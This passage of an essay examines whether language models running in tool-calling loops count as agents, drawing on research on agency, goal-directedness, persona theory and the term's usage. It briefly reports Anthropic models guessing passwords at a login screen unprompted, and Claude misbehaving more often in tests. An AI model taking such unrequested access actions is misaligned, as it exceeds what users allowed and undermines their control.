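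Milgram later studied an even closer human parallel, the *cyranoid*, a person who speaks words supplied by someone else. *Voices off*, a history of this work, recounts that the speaker agreed to the arrangement, but that Milgram recognized the hidden source could abuse it and watch the speaker take the consequences. The laptop's owner is similarly exposed, because the chatbot supplied the deletion command but the owner ran it and lost the backups.

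Many coding agents come close to this case, because they can ask for permission before each command. A user who reads and approves every request has the same power as the person who pastes commands by hand, and the model is just as free to choose what to propose. The only difference is that the software enters the commands. This system is clearly an agent under the loop definition. Under the delegation definition, it would stop being an agent when the user turns on approvals and become one again when the user turns them off. The degree definition fits this case best, since approvals reduce independent execution and leave the other three components unchanged.

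## Whether a tool-calling loop makes a model an agent

Turning command approvals on or off changes nothing in a coding model's weights, so that setting can hardly decide whether the model is an agent. There is a more direct argument that it is one, with two premises:

1. Anything that acts on its surroundings, takes in the effects and adjusts its next actions toward a goal is an agent.
2. A model in a tool-calling loop does all of these things.

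It follows that a model in a tool-calling loop is an agent.

The first premise is close to standard usage in AI. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) notes that the field commonly uses "agent" for software that observes an outside environment and acts on it in a closed loop. The second premise fits order 4417, which the model looked up, saw hadn't shipped and cancelled for that reason. The effects have to come from outside the model, because a model that writes its own tool results takes in nothing new and risks self-delusion. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

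### Stricter tests of agency

A thermostat counts as an agent under the first premise, which makes many people suspect that the premise is too broad. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that AI researchers' conditions for agency are much looser than the ones people apply to humans.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter condition, that an agent would change its *policy* (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A firm meets this condition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

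Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability $q=0.9$, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and $p$ falls to 0.25. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knew this would head left in order to slip right. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would do just as well on the original ice, so watching the two mice there could never tell them apart. Changing the ice would.

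A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy is frozen once training ends. A language model's weights are also frozen while it runs, so the training process seems to be the agent and the model only its product.

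I don't think much of this objection survives contact with how the shop's model works, though, because the model reads descriptions of its tools.

Suppose the developer changes `cancel_order` so that it only puts an order on hold, and updates the description to match. The model would probably stop using the tool for cancellations, even though its weights stay the same. Kenton and colleagues class humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed, and note that plain language is an easy way to inform humans. It can also inform a language model, but not a thermostat.

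*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tried this kind of test on GPT-4 by observing what the model did, then changing the scenario so that some outcome was already guaranteed. If the model then behaved differently, that outcome was part of its reason for acting. In one trial, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user's question already contained "banana", but kept hinting when the question contained "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

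The test can also give a wrong result, because any edit that guarantees an outcome also adds words to the context, and the model may be reacting to those words. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence revealed what the text was about or made the model more cautious. These trials were a handful of chats without tools, so they illustrate the reply to the frozen-weights objection but are weak evidence for it.

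Part of the disagreement is about what counts as changing a policy. The model's rule for turning a context into token probabilities never changes during inference, but its treatment of orders does. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the answer depends on whether a policy counts as adaptive whenever its output changes, or only when its output for the same input changes. They argue that a system's boundary, its goals and the source of its actions depend on similar choices, which together make up a *reference frame*. Kenton and colleagues likewise concede that their method finds agents only relative to the variables someone chooses to model.

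*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But speed also depends on a reference frame, and it is still worth measuring. For the shop, the useful frame is one that counts a change in which orders the model cancels as a change in behavior.

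Some accounts require much more of an agent. *Transforming Agency* (2024) starts from theories that tie the mind to a living body, under which an agent is the product of its own activity, generates its own norms and is the lasting source of its interaction with the world. The paper finds that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, and it describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". A tool-calling loop might help a model meet the third condition, since the model can start an exchange with a database unprompted, but it doesn't help with the other two.

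Philosophers often require that an agent's actions be "up to" it. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that traditional accounts of this kind take humans as the standard and so exclude most animals as well. It is reasonable to reserve "agent" for people or living things, but then the first premise fails for every machine, regardless of the details of the loop.

### Where the goal comes from

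One objection to the second premise is that the goal belongs to someone else. The customer wanted order 4417 cancelled, and the model only carried out the request. Willison writes that humans form their own goals and intentions and act on them, and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort".

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that humans mostly set the goals of today's AI systems, leaving them to work out subgoals and plans. But they don't treat this as disqualifying. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

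- representing its surroundings and its options
- having goals and directing resources at them
- estimating the value of each option
- choosing and starting an action
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a low agency profile but, on their view, some claim to being an agent. So does a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor. A driverless taxi has a higher agency profile, even though the passenger chooses the destination, because no passenger could specify every turn and split-second reaction.

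People also work toward goals that others give them. An accountant who files a client's tax return is acting, even though the client wanted it done. The comparison is imperfect because the accountant chose the job and had goals before the client arrived. Still, "nothing of the sort" is too strong if it is meant to include subgoals. For instance, Anthropic's models guessed passwords at a login screen when no user had asked them to.

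Another worry is that the model doesn't pursue its given goal steadily enough to count as an agent. Poor results alone can't show this, because the model may lack the ability to do the task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then checked whether it used those abilities in the full task. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, especially in gathering information.

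In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. At each step, the model received a text map of a maze and chose a direction. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

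When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. Perhaps the model goes for keys because a key in a game or story nearly always has a use. The researchers could also decode a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. These results look like real but imperfect pursuit of a goal, at least for one model in a maze it could see in full.

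### Which part is the agent

The second premise also attributes to the model things that the harness does, such as running the calls and keeping the history.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that an observer must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings and recognize it as the same agent later. They say both are difficult with a language model because it stores nothing between runs, its output is partly random, a small change in wording can alter its behavior, and it interacts with the world only through text. In their view, adding the history to the context doesn't fix this, because the apparent continuity then depends on whoever edits the history. Arora's weather demonstration, in which the model treated an edited tool call as its own, is a small example.

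This is a good reason to call the model and harness together the agent, but less clearly a reason to deny that there is an agent. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, an explanation of what cancelled order 4417 has to include the harness, because it ran the function, but an explanation of why that order was chosen will mostly concern the model. A brain can't cancel an order by itself either, although it stays in one body, while developers often move a model between harnesses.

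The continuity that concerns Perrier and Bennett is better treated as a matter of degree. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behavior unified in purpose. By that standard, a loop that loses the record of a cancellation when the harness compacts its history is less of an agent than one that keeps it.

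### Simulated agents

The most fundamental objection to the second premise comes from the theory that a language model simulates characters. On this theory, the helpful assistant is a character that may seem to have goals, but the model simulating it has none.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the hidden object in a game of 20 questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot doesn't settle on an object at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the person gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the person asks it to generate that last reply again, it may name a different object. They think the model similarly keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. They conclude that a chatbot acts but "doesn't act *for itself*", and that the underlying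 simulator has no agency at all.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose a newer version, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some evidence. Its experiments used models fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, such as friendly, helpful people who talk about crows in response to a trigger. The Assistant picked up such habits, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. This is easy to explain if the model represents the Assistant as one more character.

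The main reply is that reinforcement learning changes what kind of system the model is. A chess program trained to predict grandmasters' moves will also reproduce their likely mistakes. A program that learns by playing and being rewarded for wins, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did, tries to win from any position. Both play strong chess, but only the first imitates a player. Models trained with rewards on millions of tool calls have had a good deal of the second kind of training.

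Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. They said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affected their view, and that such training might break down the distinction between simulator and character. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short account of the newer theory, also leaves open whether later training gives a model goals and agency beyond those of its characters. It adds that models with longer and more intensive training may become less like personas.

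The password guessing fits this reply, since Anthropic traced it to training tasks in which guessing had worked. But a defender of the persona theory could answer that training had selected a more reckless character. The model would make the same guesses under either explanation, so the guessing isn't evidence for one over the other.

The argument about tool-calling loops may not depend on whether a model acts for itself or only role-plays doing so. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can send email or access a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences. A user tricked into sending real money would find little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a part. They accept that the distinction then starts to look "a little moot".

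Tools also remove some of the inconsistency seen in the guessing game. If the chatbot writes its chosen object to a file at the start and reads the file at the end, regenerating the last reply won't produce a different object. Likewise, once a character has cancelled an order, later text has to fit the database's record of the cancellation. A simulated character that reads real results and chooses real actions toward a goal does everything the second premise requires. The simulator view is still useful for predicting behavior, because a character can change with the context in ways that a fixed set of goals would not. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name.

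### Agency and accountability

Willison calls a tool-calling loop an agent but says it cannot be held accountable. He cites a 1979 IBM training slide, which says a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. He adds that it makes no sense to put an AI agent on a performance improvement plan.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* gives a philosophical version of this view. It argues that only an agent that can make commitments and own its actions can be morally responsible, and that a language model's apparent intentions are derived rather than its own.

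Neither point defeats the argument from the two premises, which isn't about responsibility. A guide dog acts on its surroundings, notices the effects and adjusts toward a goal, but nobody expects it to answer for an accident as a person would. Willison's point is more useful as advice about who should answer for mistakes. If the model cancels the wrong order, the shop owes the customer a refund and an apology, whether or not the software is called an agent.

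### The dispute over the word

Whether or not these systems are agents, "agent" might still be a bad word to use. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) gives the example of two papers at the same AI conference. One used the word for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other for programs that learned to play hide and seek through reinforcement learning. Bent argues that such differences make research hard to compare, because each agent benchmark tests whatever its creators assume an agent to be. The confusion can then spread to policy through definitions that researchers haven't agreed on.

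Bent would require an agent to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep an up-to-date representation of its surroundings between interactions. Systems that qualify would receive a level on each of five scales, such as autonomy and *temporal coherence*. The shop's model would probably qualify if its history lasts from one interaction to the next. An assistant that only searches the web would probably not meet the first requirement, so many products now sold as research agents would need a new name. Bent also avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight, so the proposal could clarify the vocabulary without settling the argument above.

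Botti makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the field already had good terms. In this view, "agentic AI" is mostly a new label for intelligent agents, and "multiagentic" for *multi-agent systems*, which researchers have studied for decades. Botti's standard diagram of an agent has a box with a question mark between what the agent senses and what it does, and a language model is one of several techniques that can go in the box. Botti therefore assumes that these systems are agents.

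Botti worries that developers will repeat old work. A US defense research program began designing common languages for software agents to exchange knowledge around 1990, and a standards body started issuing communication protocols for them in 1996. Researchers later studied how agents can negotiate, divide up tasks and judge whom to trust. Developers who connect several language models face the same problems. Not all of the older work will transfer, because its agents exchanged messages in formal languages and today's can use ordinary English, but it is still better to read it critically than to start again.

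In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle write that technology corporations and startups have stirred up hype about agents, which public bodies and even critics increasingly repeat. They also reject the assumption behind the hype that agency belongs purely to an individual system. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and the polling company Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI said they were exploring or building agents. When almost everyone in a field claims to be working on agents, a buyer can learn very little about a particular product from the word "agent".

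Willison used to agree, and called the term "the ultimate in buzzword bingo". By September 2025 he had changed his mind, after noticing that he could use the term in conversation without first defining it. When an engineer claims to be building an agent, he now assumes they mean a tool-calling loop. He assumes this only of people who build these systems, and still advises asking everyone else what they mean.

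That limit makes his view compatible with much of Bent's. Engineers can share a meaning while researchers in other branches of AI use a different one, and European regulators were still using several in August 2026. Willison's evidence is mainly his own experience and the way model providers document their tools. But his definition fits how developers now write about their work, and it gives them a word for a specific design they can build and test. A law or a benchmark needs a more detailed definition, because Willison's doesn't separate assistants that only read from those that make changes.
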